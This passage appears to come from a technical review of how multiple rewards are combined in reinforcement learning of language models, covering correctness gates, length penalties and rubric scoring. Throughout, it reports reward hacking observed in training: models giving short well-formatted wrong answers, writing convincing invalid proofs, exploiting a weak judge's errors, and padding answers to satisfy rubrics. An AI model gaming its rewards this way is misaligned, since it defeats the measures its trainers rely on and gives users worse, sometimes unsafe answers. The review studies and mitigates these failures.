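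The quality of a solution's reasoning is harder to measure than its brevity or speed, and a model can learn to write reasoning that only looks good. Tu and colleagues compared three ways of adding a judge's rating of the reasoning to a reward for correct proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 105 problems, with expert-written hints that they removed at test time. Accuracy was 45.65 percent with a hard gate, 41.30 percent with a soft gate that let wrong solutions earn some credit, and 39.13 percent with a plain weighted sum.

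The test set had only 46 problems, so these figures correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct solutions. Chance could easily produce gaps of two or three problems. In training without hints, accuracy ranged from 23.91 to 34.78 percent across three random seeds, a wider spread than the gap between the hard gate and the sum.

The hard gate also benefited from tuning. The team tried nine combinations of its two settings, and the best scored 45.65 percent. The other eight averaged 41.6 percent, about the same as the soft gate, and the worst scored 39.37 percent, about the same as the sum. The search appears to have used the same 46 test problems, and the paper reports no similar search for the alternatives.

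The training setup put the weighted sum at a further disadvantage. Each group had only two responses, so normalization gives the better one the same advantage however small the difference. If the ungated version kept the weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for reasoning, a correct solution always outscores a wrong one, so the sum and the hard gate give the same training signal for every pair that contains a correct solution. When both solutions are wrong, the gate gives no training signal, while the sum pushes the model toward the more convincing wrong solution as strongly as it would push it toward a correct one. At a success rate of 30 percent, both solutions would be wrong in about half of all pairs.

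Tu and colleagues also report a "reward-hacking rate", the share of wrong solutions whose reasoning the judge rated 3 or higher out of 5. It was 34.2 percent for the sum, 18.7 percent for the soft gate and 0.0 percent for the hard gate. The last figure cannot be right under that definition, because the average rating for the hard gate over all test solutions was 3.89. If every correct solution had scored 5 and every wrong one 2, the average would have been only 3.37. The judge's instructions cap wrong solutions at 3, so an average of 3.89 would require a rate of about 95 percent or more.

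The 0.0 percent follows from the gate's definition. A hard gate gives wrong solutions no reward, so none of them can receive credit for reasoning. The figure does not measure how often the model still wrote convincing but invalid proofs.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of hard gate for programming. A learned reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, and this score is added to the reward only if the program passes all its tests. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5 percent across several benchmarks with this reward and 54.9 percent with rewards for correctness and format alone. A gated reasoning score can therefore help, but this comparison measures the effect of adding the score, not of gating it.

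### Changing the weights during training

An alternative to a gate is to keep the sum and move weight toward whichever reward is lagging. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three rewards for mathematics: a correct answer, a required layout and a length limit. The length reward was lenient, with full reward for any response of up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000, where generation stopped.

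The equal sum still failed. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with it on 10,000 problems lowered the model's average accuracy on three test sets from 55.92 to 37.53 percent and raised its layout score from 25.58 to 94.36. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8 to 9.0 percent. The model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. A long solution risks reaching the length limit before it completes the required layout, which would lose both auxiliary rewards.

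The remedy gives each reward a priority and sets the weights in proportion:

priority = shortfall × volatility × lack of progress

The shortfall term is large when a reward's average is below the average of all the rewards. The volatility term is large when the reward's scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and the last term is large when the reward has stopped improving. This method reached 60.72 percent accuracy. Its layout score was 70.19, well below the equal sum's, so the gain in accuracy came with some loss of compliance.

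Yuan and colleagues tested one fixed sum that favored accuracy, weighting it 1.5 and each auxiliary reward 0.75, and it reached 45.92 percent. With these weights, a wrong answer that satisfies both auxiliary rewards still scores the same as a correct answer that satisfies neither. The adaptive method can favor accuracy much more strongly, putting about 89 percent of the total weight on it if 30 percent of answers are correct, 95 percent satisfy each auxiliary reward and none of the averages is changing. The study did not test a gate or a fixed sum with that 89 percent weighting. Such a fixed sum would have shown whether the gain comes from adapting the weights or simply from weighting accuracy heavily.

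The training algorithm mattered almost as much as the weights. With PPO in place of GRPO, the equal sum finished at 54.34 percent accuracy, close to the starting model, and the adaptive method reached 57.79 percent. With each reward normalized separately, the equal sum reached 52.54 percent and the adaptive method 57.24 percent. These are single runs, and the adaptive method's accuracy ranged from 54.45 to 60.72 percent as the team varied its settings, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The 18-point fall under GRPO is too large to attribute to such variation, but it did not recur on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which improved from 8.49 to 15.87 percent under the equal sum and to 18.60 percent with adaptive weights.

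### How far built-in exploits represent ordinary training

The reward for negative answers represents a flaw nobody has noticed, since no developer would knowingly include it. A gate helps against such a flaw only if the flaw is in the auxiliary reward. Li and colleagues based the primary reward in their experiments on comparing answers with known solutions or running tests, so the gate relied on a reliable check of correctness.

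The brevity reward is closer to practice, but its design made the exploit unusually attractive. A nine-token guess earned as much as a 199-token solution, and only 1 to 2 percent of the starting Qwen models' responses were short enough to earn anything. The 512-token limit also kept early success rates low, and group normalization cancels a small weight when success rates are low. The 30-billion-parameter model had a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity threshold of 512. When trained on the equal sum, it fell to bare guesses early on, partly recovered, and finished at 57.9 percent accuracy, compared with 66.3 percent for the gate and 70.8 percent for correctness alone. The sum's disadvantage was much smaller than in the main experiments.

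Rewards can also fail when nobody designed them to be exploitable. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The reward combined a judge model's ratings of each step with a score for the finished edit. When the step ratings had a fixed weight of 0.5, they kept rising while the model completed fewer tasks and its final scores fell. The model had learned to reason at excessive length and make redundant tool calls. On three of the four kinds of task, it did worse than a model trained on the final score alone.

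Some other combinations of rewards cause little trouble when summed. Yuan and colleagues trained the Qwen model on learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. The equal sum raised the average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights added only 0.6 points. Correctness and an easy shortcut are close to the opposite case, so the collapses in this section show how badly a sum can fail but can't be used to estimate how often sums fail.

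The trailer experiment also shows a benefit that a gate might lose. Early in training, the step ratings improved the model's use of its tools. Zhao and colleagues kept this benefit by reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On the longest task, the final score was 0.293, compared with 0.239 for the fixed weight and 0.201 for no step ratings. A gate that rewarded good steps only after a successful edit would have withheld the ratings from failed attempts, and the starting model scored only 0.152 on that task.

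## Length rewards paid only for correct answers

The main brevity reward in the previous section required a response under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for mathematics. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, often repeating themselves, and their developers usually want a milder length reward that removes the excess without losing correct answers. Experiments with such rewards test gates under more ordinary conditions, and one study varied both the gate and the weight.

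### Four weights, with and without a gate

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. A response received the length reward if it had at most 4,000 tokens. The team fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and tested four weights on length, each with both a plain sum and an anchored gate, which gives the length reward only to correct answers. They ran every combination with standard GRPO and with their own method, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. Each cell shows the average accuracy on five test sets, then the percentage of responses over 4,000 tokens. Before training, the figures were 68.0 and 54.2.

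| Length weight | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

Training with the weighted sum did not collapse at any weight. Even equal weights nearly eliminated overlong responses and left average accuracy unchanged. The two rewards were fairly compatible here, since 74 percent of the starting model's responses on MATH, one of the easier test sets, already met the length limit. On AIME, a hard contest, only 14 percent met it, and accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent under GRPO with equal weights.

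The gate raised average accuracy by about 2 points in seven of the eight comparisons and did not change it in the eighth. Many more responses also exceeded the length limit, up to 51 percent on AIME. This is expected because, under the gate, a long wrong answer gets no less reward than a short one, and hard problems produce many wrong answers.

It is difficult to say how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from weaker pressure on length, because the two methods were never compared at similar violation rates. At most 2.1 percent of responses exceeded the limit under any weighted sum, compared with at least 4.9 percent under every gate. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the weights does not reliably change the model's priorities, which fits the results for length weights from 1 to 0.5. At 0.25, however, AIME accuracy was 3.1 points higher than at equal weights under GRPO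 and 1.6 points higher under GDPO, and violations also rose. A weight of 0.1 might have had a larger effect, but the team did not test it. They also did not report a run on correctness alone, which would have shown how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the gate. Under GRPO at equal weights, the gate did worse on both accuracy and length violations than a weighted sum with a length weight of 0.25. Under GDPO, the same gate gained 1.6 points of accuracy and kept violations below 5 percent.

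In their programming experiments, Liu and colleagues gated the length reward in every run and then added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. This reward is easier to earn than the reward for passing tests, but it did little damage. The average share of tests passed rose on three of four test sets under GRPO and fell on all four under GDPO, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. On one set, the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile dropped from about 14 to 4 percent under GRPO. A program has to run before it can pass a test, so the easier reward mostly encouraged the same behavior as the reward for passing tests.

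### Penalties that still rank wrong answers

Li, Lou and colleagues added a length term to the task reward at several strengths. At each strength, the model quickly shortened its responses and its task reward fell. Multiplying the task reward by a length score avoided this. They also tried the length penalty from Kimi k1.5, an earlier reasoning model, but left out the results because training collapsed.

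The Kimi penalty comes close to a gate. The shortest correct answer in a group gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short, but it loses up to 0.5 if it is longer than the midpoint between the group's shortest and longest responses. In a group with no correct answer, a short wrong answer therefore scores higher than a long one, and group normalization turns that difference into a full-strength update. Li, Lou and colleagues blame the missing gate. That explanation fits, but they did not test it separately.

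*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) offers a proof that length penalties on wrong answers are unstable. It claims that the normalized advantages of two wrong answers grow without limit as their lengths converge. In a group of two, however, the difference in reward and the standard deviation shrink in proportion, so the advantages stay at +1 and −1 however close the lengths are.

### Gated penalties that lowered accuracy

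A full gate keeps length from affecting how wrong answers are ranked, but Li, Lou and colleagues found that some gated penalties did a lot of harm. These results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 steps. MATH500 is much easier than AIME.

| Training reward | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
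| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Gated penalty, λ = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Gated penalty, λ = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Multiplication by a length score | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

Both limits penalize correct answers that exceed them. If an overlong correct answer loses its whole reward, the limit is an AND rule, and the damage occurs where we would expect from such a rule, on hard problems where few answers are both correct and short.

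The gated penalty did the opposite and damaged the easy problems. Its formula is

R = P · [1 − λ · σ((length − mean length) / s)]

where P is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the standard deviation of length in the group. With λ = 0.2, every correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, so a wrong answer can never profit from being short. The model nevertheless learned to skip steps it needed. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote one line of faulty working and answered −2i. The correct answer is −2 + 7i.

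Li, Lou and colleagues blame the division by s. On easy problems the responses have similar lengths, so s is small and a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. For example, a response of average length loses 0.50λ. A response 20 tokens longer loses 0.51λ if s is 500, but 0.88λ if s is 10.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because cutting λ to a twentieth left responses almost as short. At λ = 0.01, every correct answer earns at least 0.99. In a group of 16 with even one failure, the average reward is below 0.94, so every correct answer has a positive advantage. The penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage only when all 16 are correct, and in those groups normalization cancels λ. Those groups probably caused most of the damage. Li, Lou and colleagues' multiplicative length score would produce nearly the same advantages there as the penalty, but they exclude all-correct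 groups when they train with their own method. If they kept those groups when training with the penalty, that difference may matter more than the formula.

The original version of the penalty does not have this weakness. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that Arora and Zanette, who invented the penalty, used RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation, so with λ = 0.01 an advantage in an all-correct group would be at most about 0.01. Li, Lou and colleagues say they based all their experiments on GRPO, so the fall from 87.2 to 60.5 is best read as a failure of the penalty when combined with GRPO.

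Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Think Dense, Not Long*. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models using GRPO with a gated penalty proportional to length. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 81.2 to 76.1 percent for one model and from 86.9 to 77.2 percent for the other. On MATH500, it fell by a point or less.

Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong answers, which get no reward and so lower the length baseline against which GRPO compares correct ones. The algebra gives this explanation little support, because wrong answers also lower the average reward. On balance, a correct answer of typical length gets a larger advantage when more of the group fails. The harm was also greatest on the easiest problems, where wrong answers are rarest.

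The results support their remedy better than their explanation. The remedy compares lengths only among correct answers, limits how much length can affect the reward, scales the result by the share of answers that are correct, and uses RLOO. On the first model, it scored 86.2 percent on MATH500 and 26.5 percent on AIME 2025, while the gated penalty scored 84.3 percent and 23.3 percent with responses of similar length. The gap was wider on GSM8K (85.0 percent to 76.1 percent), but the remedy's responses there were almost three times as long.

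Dropping the division by the standard deviation does not help if the penalty is large. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a gated reward that gives 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct one, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the group is correct, the average reward is 0.75p, so a longer correct answer falls below average once p exceeds two thirds, or 11 correct responses out of 16. Above that threshold, training makes every correct solution longer than the median less likely, even if its reasoning is sound. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.5, this would happen only when all 16 were correct, and training would discourage those solutions a fifth as strongly.

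### Multiplication, and gates on graded rewards

When correctness is yes-or-no, multiplying it by a positive length score creates an anchored gate, so the method that Li, Lou and colleagues favor shows how well a gate can do. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.9 to 3.0 points higher on four mathematics tests than a model trained on correctness alone, and used 28 to 65 percent fewer tokens. In programming, it scored within a point of the correctness-only model with 32 to 56 percent fewer tokens. The team suggests that shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. Alternatively, fewer responses may have reached the training limit of 16,384 tokens before giving an answer, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

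The strength of the length score, α, still needed tuning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with an average accuracy of 52.1 percent over the four tests, and training on correctness alone raised this to 59.6 percent. Adding the length score gave 62.2 percent at the chosen α of 0.33, 59.9 percent at 0.5 and 55.1 percent at 1. At an α of 1, the model therefore gained less than half as much accuracy as it did from training on correctness alone. The team chose α without looking at test results, taking the largest value at which the reward for a fully correct answer of average length almost never fell below its group's average.

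Graded rewards are a harder test. Li, Lou and colleagues trained two Qwen3 chat models on a learned reward, scaled to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid. Reward models tend to overrate long answers, so a chat model could exploit the reward by writing longer ones. Under plain GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 40.1 to 33.9 percent. When the reward was multiplied by a length score, responses averaged 859 tokens and the win rate rose to 44.1 percent. This is good evidence that a length score can curb reward hacking.

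It is weaker evidence for multiplication. For chat, the team set α to 0.00133, which makes a response of twice the average length lose about 0.13 percent more of its reward than an average one. With so small an α, the product is almost exactly

R − α · R · (length / average length)

For responses with R between 0.8 and 1, this differs from an additive penalty of strength α by at most a fifth, so a sum with an equally small weight should do nearly as well. Li, Lou and colleagues describe how they calibrated α but give no such procedure for the additive penalties, which may have been too strong.

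They also tested hard gates on the graded reward by applying the length penalty only when R exceeded a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the task reward ended below that of plain GRPO, and responses became shorter than the starting model's. The team attributes this to the sudden change at the threshold, but if α was the same as in the main chat runs, the jump was only about 0.001. The gated penalty was also stronger for middling responses than the penalty multiplied by R, and twice as strong at R = 0.5. Because the gate switched on a penalty, a response that just passed the threshold earned slightly less than one that just missed it. A bonus above the threshold, the form Liu and colleagues use, would not have this flaw. The team did not test that form, so the results count only against gated penalties on graded rewards.

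### When every version has a gate

Leng and colleagues assumed a gate and studied how to use the rewards it controls. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Every task had a length reward, and writing also had a score from a reward model. These auxiliary rewards counted in full if the primary reward was at least 0.5. Otherwise they were capped at the primary reward, so a wrong mathematics answer earned nothing for brevity. The length reward was full up to a reference length, usually the average length of the starting model's correct responses to that prompt, and fell to zero at twice that length.

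The first three rows of the table use GDPO with different weights on all the gated rewards. Figures are average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the gated rewards | Qwen 4B, math | Qwen 4B, writing | Qwen 8B, math | Qwen 8B, writing | OLMo 7B, math | OLMo 7B, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 41.3 | 62.3 | 46.6 | 66.2 | 50.2 | 58.6 |
| Weight 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.4 | 65.9 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
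| Weight 0 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 49.9 |
| Product-like aggregation | 41.2 | 60.4 | 44.2 | 65.1 | 47.6 | 60.6 |
| Order constraint | 42.2 | 66.8 | 47.4 | 73.8 | 49.0 | 64.0 |
| Order and ceiling constraints | 48.8 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 73.6 | 56.5 | 61.5 |

On the smallest model, dropping the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. The other two models showed the same trade-off. The mathematics loss from keeping the gated rewards is large for a reward that favored only correct answers. The reference length may be part of the reason, because the model is rewarded for staying close to the length of its early solutions while it is learning to solve harder problems.

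Halving the weight recovered between 0.8 and 2.6 points in mathematics, at most 28 percent of the loss. Some of that gain may be noise, because mathematics scores also moved by up to 1.3 points under the order constraint, which leaves the mathematics calculation unchanged. Leng and colleagues tried no weight between 0 and 0.5, so a small one might have kept the benefit for writing with a smaller loss in mathematics. They also ran GRPO at full weight without dividing by the standard deviation, and it scored at least six points lower in mathematics than the runs without auxiliary rewards.

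The fourth row shows a method from *GEOMA*, by Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, designed for rewards that move together or against each other, as conciseness and correctness often do. It combines rescaled rewards using Nash social welfare, an economic measure based on the product of everyone's benefits. In this experiment it scored below GDPO at full weight in mathematics on all three models and in writing on two. A product helps prevent a high score on one reward from making up for a low score on another, but the gate had already stopped wrong answers from being rewarded for brevity, so there was little of this left to prevent. The experiment doesn't show how the method would do without a gate.

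The methods in the last two rows restrict the auxiliary rewards further. Under the order constraint, a response with a higher primary reward never gets less auxiliary credit than one with a lower primary reward. The ceiling constraint gives equal auxiliary credit to all responses with a full primary reward. The order constraint raised writing scores by 4.5 to 7.6 points. Adding the ceiling constraint raised mathematics scores by 6.6 to 9.0 points, which brought the two Qwen models close to their scores without auxiliary rewards and left OLMo about 3 points below its own.

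The gain in mathematics involved a loss of brevity, as the length scores of correct answers fell during training. The benchmarks measure accuracy with a limit of 32,768 tokens and do not count length, so they show the accuracy lost because of the length reward but not the brevity gained from it.

The writing results need more care because a judge model supplied the primary reward in training and also graded the benchmarks. With a second judge from another model family, the gains from both constraints were 2.2, 5.6 and 0.9 points, down from 6.3, 7.4 and 2.9 with the first. Dropping the auxiliary rewards hurt the Qwen models more under the second judge, by about 10 points each. Without those rewards, the models scored about as well on the primary reward in training as the constrained models, but both judges rated their writing lower. The auxiliary rewards seem to have been limiting hacking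 of the primary reward itself. Most of this effect may come from the reward-model score, since among passing responses the length reward opposed the primary reward more often than it agreed with it.

Leng and colleagues also tested PAPO, a method that compares auxiliary scores only among passing responses, and it had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods on every model. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who also compared lengths only among correct responses but kept their accuracy. The likely explanation is that PAPO applies the length reward more strongly. Both methods divide length differences by their standard deviation among the correct or passing responses. PAPO then adds the result at full weight, while Peng and colleagues first squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 and shrink it further when fewer answers in the group are correct. Peng and colleagues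 also started from models that already wrote far more than they needed to, and could cut a good deal before losing useful reasoning.

In all the fully gated versions, wrong answers to mathematics problems earned no reward for being short. The accuracy losses came from how training ranked the correct answers, which the gate does not control. A developer who wants short correct answers has to rank them partly by length. Weights and normalization determine how much length counts, and a weighted sum requires the same settings.

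## Rubrics whose criteria must hold together

Medical questions and open-ended science questions rarely have a single checkable answer on which to gate the reward. For these, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and use a judge model to check which criteria a response meets. The reward is usually the weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. A response to a question about a car accident can then omit the advice to seek urgent care and make up the lost points by naming warning signs, tests and common injuries.

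### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can exploit a rubric by satisfying the judge without meeting the criteria, or by meeting the criteria with a poor answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, rewarded by either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more advanced models from different developers, not used in training, graded the results. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

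To find judge errors, the team had the panel apply the same rubrics to the same responses. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at about the same growing rate.

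The most common error, accounting for a third of all wrong credits, was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. This error can affect conjunctive rubrics, because some of them rely on a judge model to enforce the conjunction.

Two other papers study judge errors more directly. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes the evidence that a criterion requires and checks whether the judge still gives credit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to the judge and tracks how they lead to hacking during training.

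To find gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's preferences with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

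Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. About 90 percent of the rubric weight went to content criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and only 9 percent went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for content criteria and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the checks on errors and unwanted content. The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Across training checkpoints for the same prompt, the score on content criteria rose with the number of false claims and had almost no relation to the error rate.

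The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric, which required judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The comparison was closer on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The panel preferred the untrained model on 57 percent of the HealthBench prompts where both ways of judging gave a majority verdict. The study has one run per configuration, all using the weighted sum, so it cannot show whether another rule would have prevented the decline.

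### The same medical criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made that comparison with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The medical results use two scores from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Its agreement with physicians on the appropriateness criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

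The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a paragraph, and adds a failure clause, which is a condition under which the whole group gets no credit, such as delaying urgent care. For the car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognizing the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the expected tests, and communicating clearly. Another version groups the original criteria without rewording them, and a third has the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10. The figures below are averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

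| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
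| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting model answered a user who wrote only "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

Changing how the criteria combine makes a real difference. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and all three grouped runs beat all three summed runs. The pattern was the same for the larger model, whose appropriateness was 29.5 under the sum, 45.8 under ProRubric and 47.6 under the single overall score.

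However, the gain does not depend on strict conjunction. When each group could earn none, one third, two thirds or all of its weight, appropriateness was 36.3, compared with 36.8 for ProRubric, a difference within the variation between runs. A single overall score, with no groups, did as well. The paper therefore does not claim that hard conjunction is the better operator. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns credit by itself.

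The conjunction was probably also less strict in practice than in the formula. The judge is told that everything in a group of criteria must hold, then gives one verdict for the group, so the training program does not multiply separate verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often overlook part of such a requirement. In the single-group version, if 20 criteria each hold 70 percent of the time, the earlier calculation implies that 99 percent of the sampled groups of responses would contain no passes. Yet about a third contained both passes and failures, so the judge was probably treating the paragraph of criteria as a general standard. In the other two thirds, every response got the same reward, which may explain the lower coverage.

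None of these rewards preserved the untrained model's appropriateness. In a repeat of the experiment with regular checkpoints, appropriateness under the summed reward fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did better than any of these rewards, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered the model's scores on a medical exam and a graduate-level science test by more than 5 points each.

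### Shorter answers, new weights and a KL penalty

A modest excess of length was not the main cause of the damage under the summed reward. Halving the response limit made the trained model's answers 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test does not show how answers of the untrained model's length would score.

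They also tried one other set of weights, which tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into penalties. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Only 13.5 percent of criteria were critical, so if the original weights were roughly equal, these criteria still made up only about 38 percent of the positive weight. This sensible adjustment by hand was not enough, but they did not search for better weights, so the weighted sum was not a tuned baseline.

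The KL penalty had a much larger effect:

| Reward and KL coefficient | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

The paper concludes that the KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. At a coefficient of 0.04, both models end up close to the starting model. But equal coefficients do not mean equal distance from the starting model, and at 0.01 the two rewards gave very different results. Comparing the sum at 0.04 with ProRubric at 0.01 is more informative, because they reached similar appropriateness. In that comparison ProRubric had 2.1 points more coverage, a much smaller advantage than the 20-point gap in appropriateness at 0.01. This resembles the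 result for ensembles, where the mean needed a stronger KL penalty than the minimum.

### Other subjects and other judges

The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare results across these subjects, they scored each answer on four general questions, including whether it addressed the main request first and avoided unnecessary material. The table shows how much this score changed from the untrained model's. The last two columns show how often each judge, without seeing a rubric, preferred the untrained model's answer to that of the model trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties.

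| Subject | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The weighted sum improved writing, so adding up criteria does not always cause harm. In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers, it did so because they were more complete, even though it rated almost all of them redundant when asked about redundancy alone. GPT-5.6-luna did not rate the completeness as worth the extra length. The judges also disagreed about ProRubric in medicine, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33 percent of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna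 in 80 percent. Whether ProRubric improved the medical model therefore depends on the judge, although both judges scored it above the weighted sum on the physicians' criteria.

In science, changing only the scoring rule helped little. Grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science rubrics had about eight criteria per question and already included penalties, whereas the other rubrics had about 30 and only positive weights. Many science criteria require a specific derivation, which a model cannot satisfy just by mentioning a term.

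With the smaller model, ProRubric averaged 46.9 across seven benchmarks covering all four subjects, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum. ProRubric scored 1.8 points lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of a research topic. The weighted sum gives credit for each item separately, which is an advantage when a user wants an exhaustive list.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

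Some criteria only make sense if another criterion is met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that earns credit for using evidence even though its facts are wrong. Penalties can have the same problem, as when an answer loses points for lacking a medical disclaimer even though it gives no medical advice.

Their method has a language model mark these dependencies in each rubric before training. The score for each criterion then becomes

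adjusted score = judge's score × [q + (1 − q) · λ]

where q is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of credit that remains if that condition fails. If there are several conditions, the bracket appears once for each. The team set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion does not apply at all unless the condition holds. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.2 for sound facts, a strong prerequisite. The weighted sum counts the full 0.9. The soft rule counts 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32, and a hard gate counts nothing.

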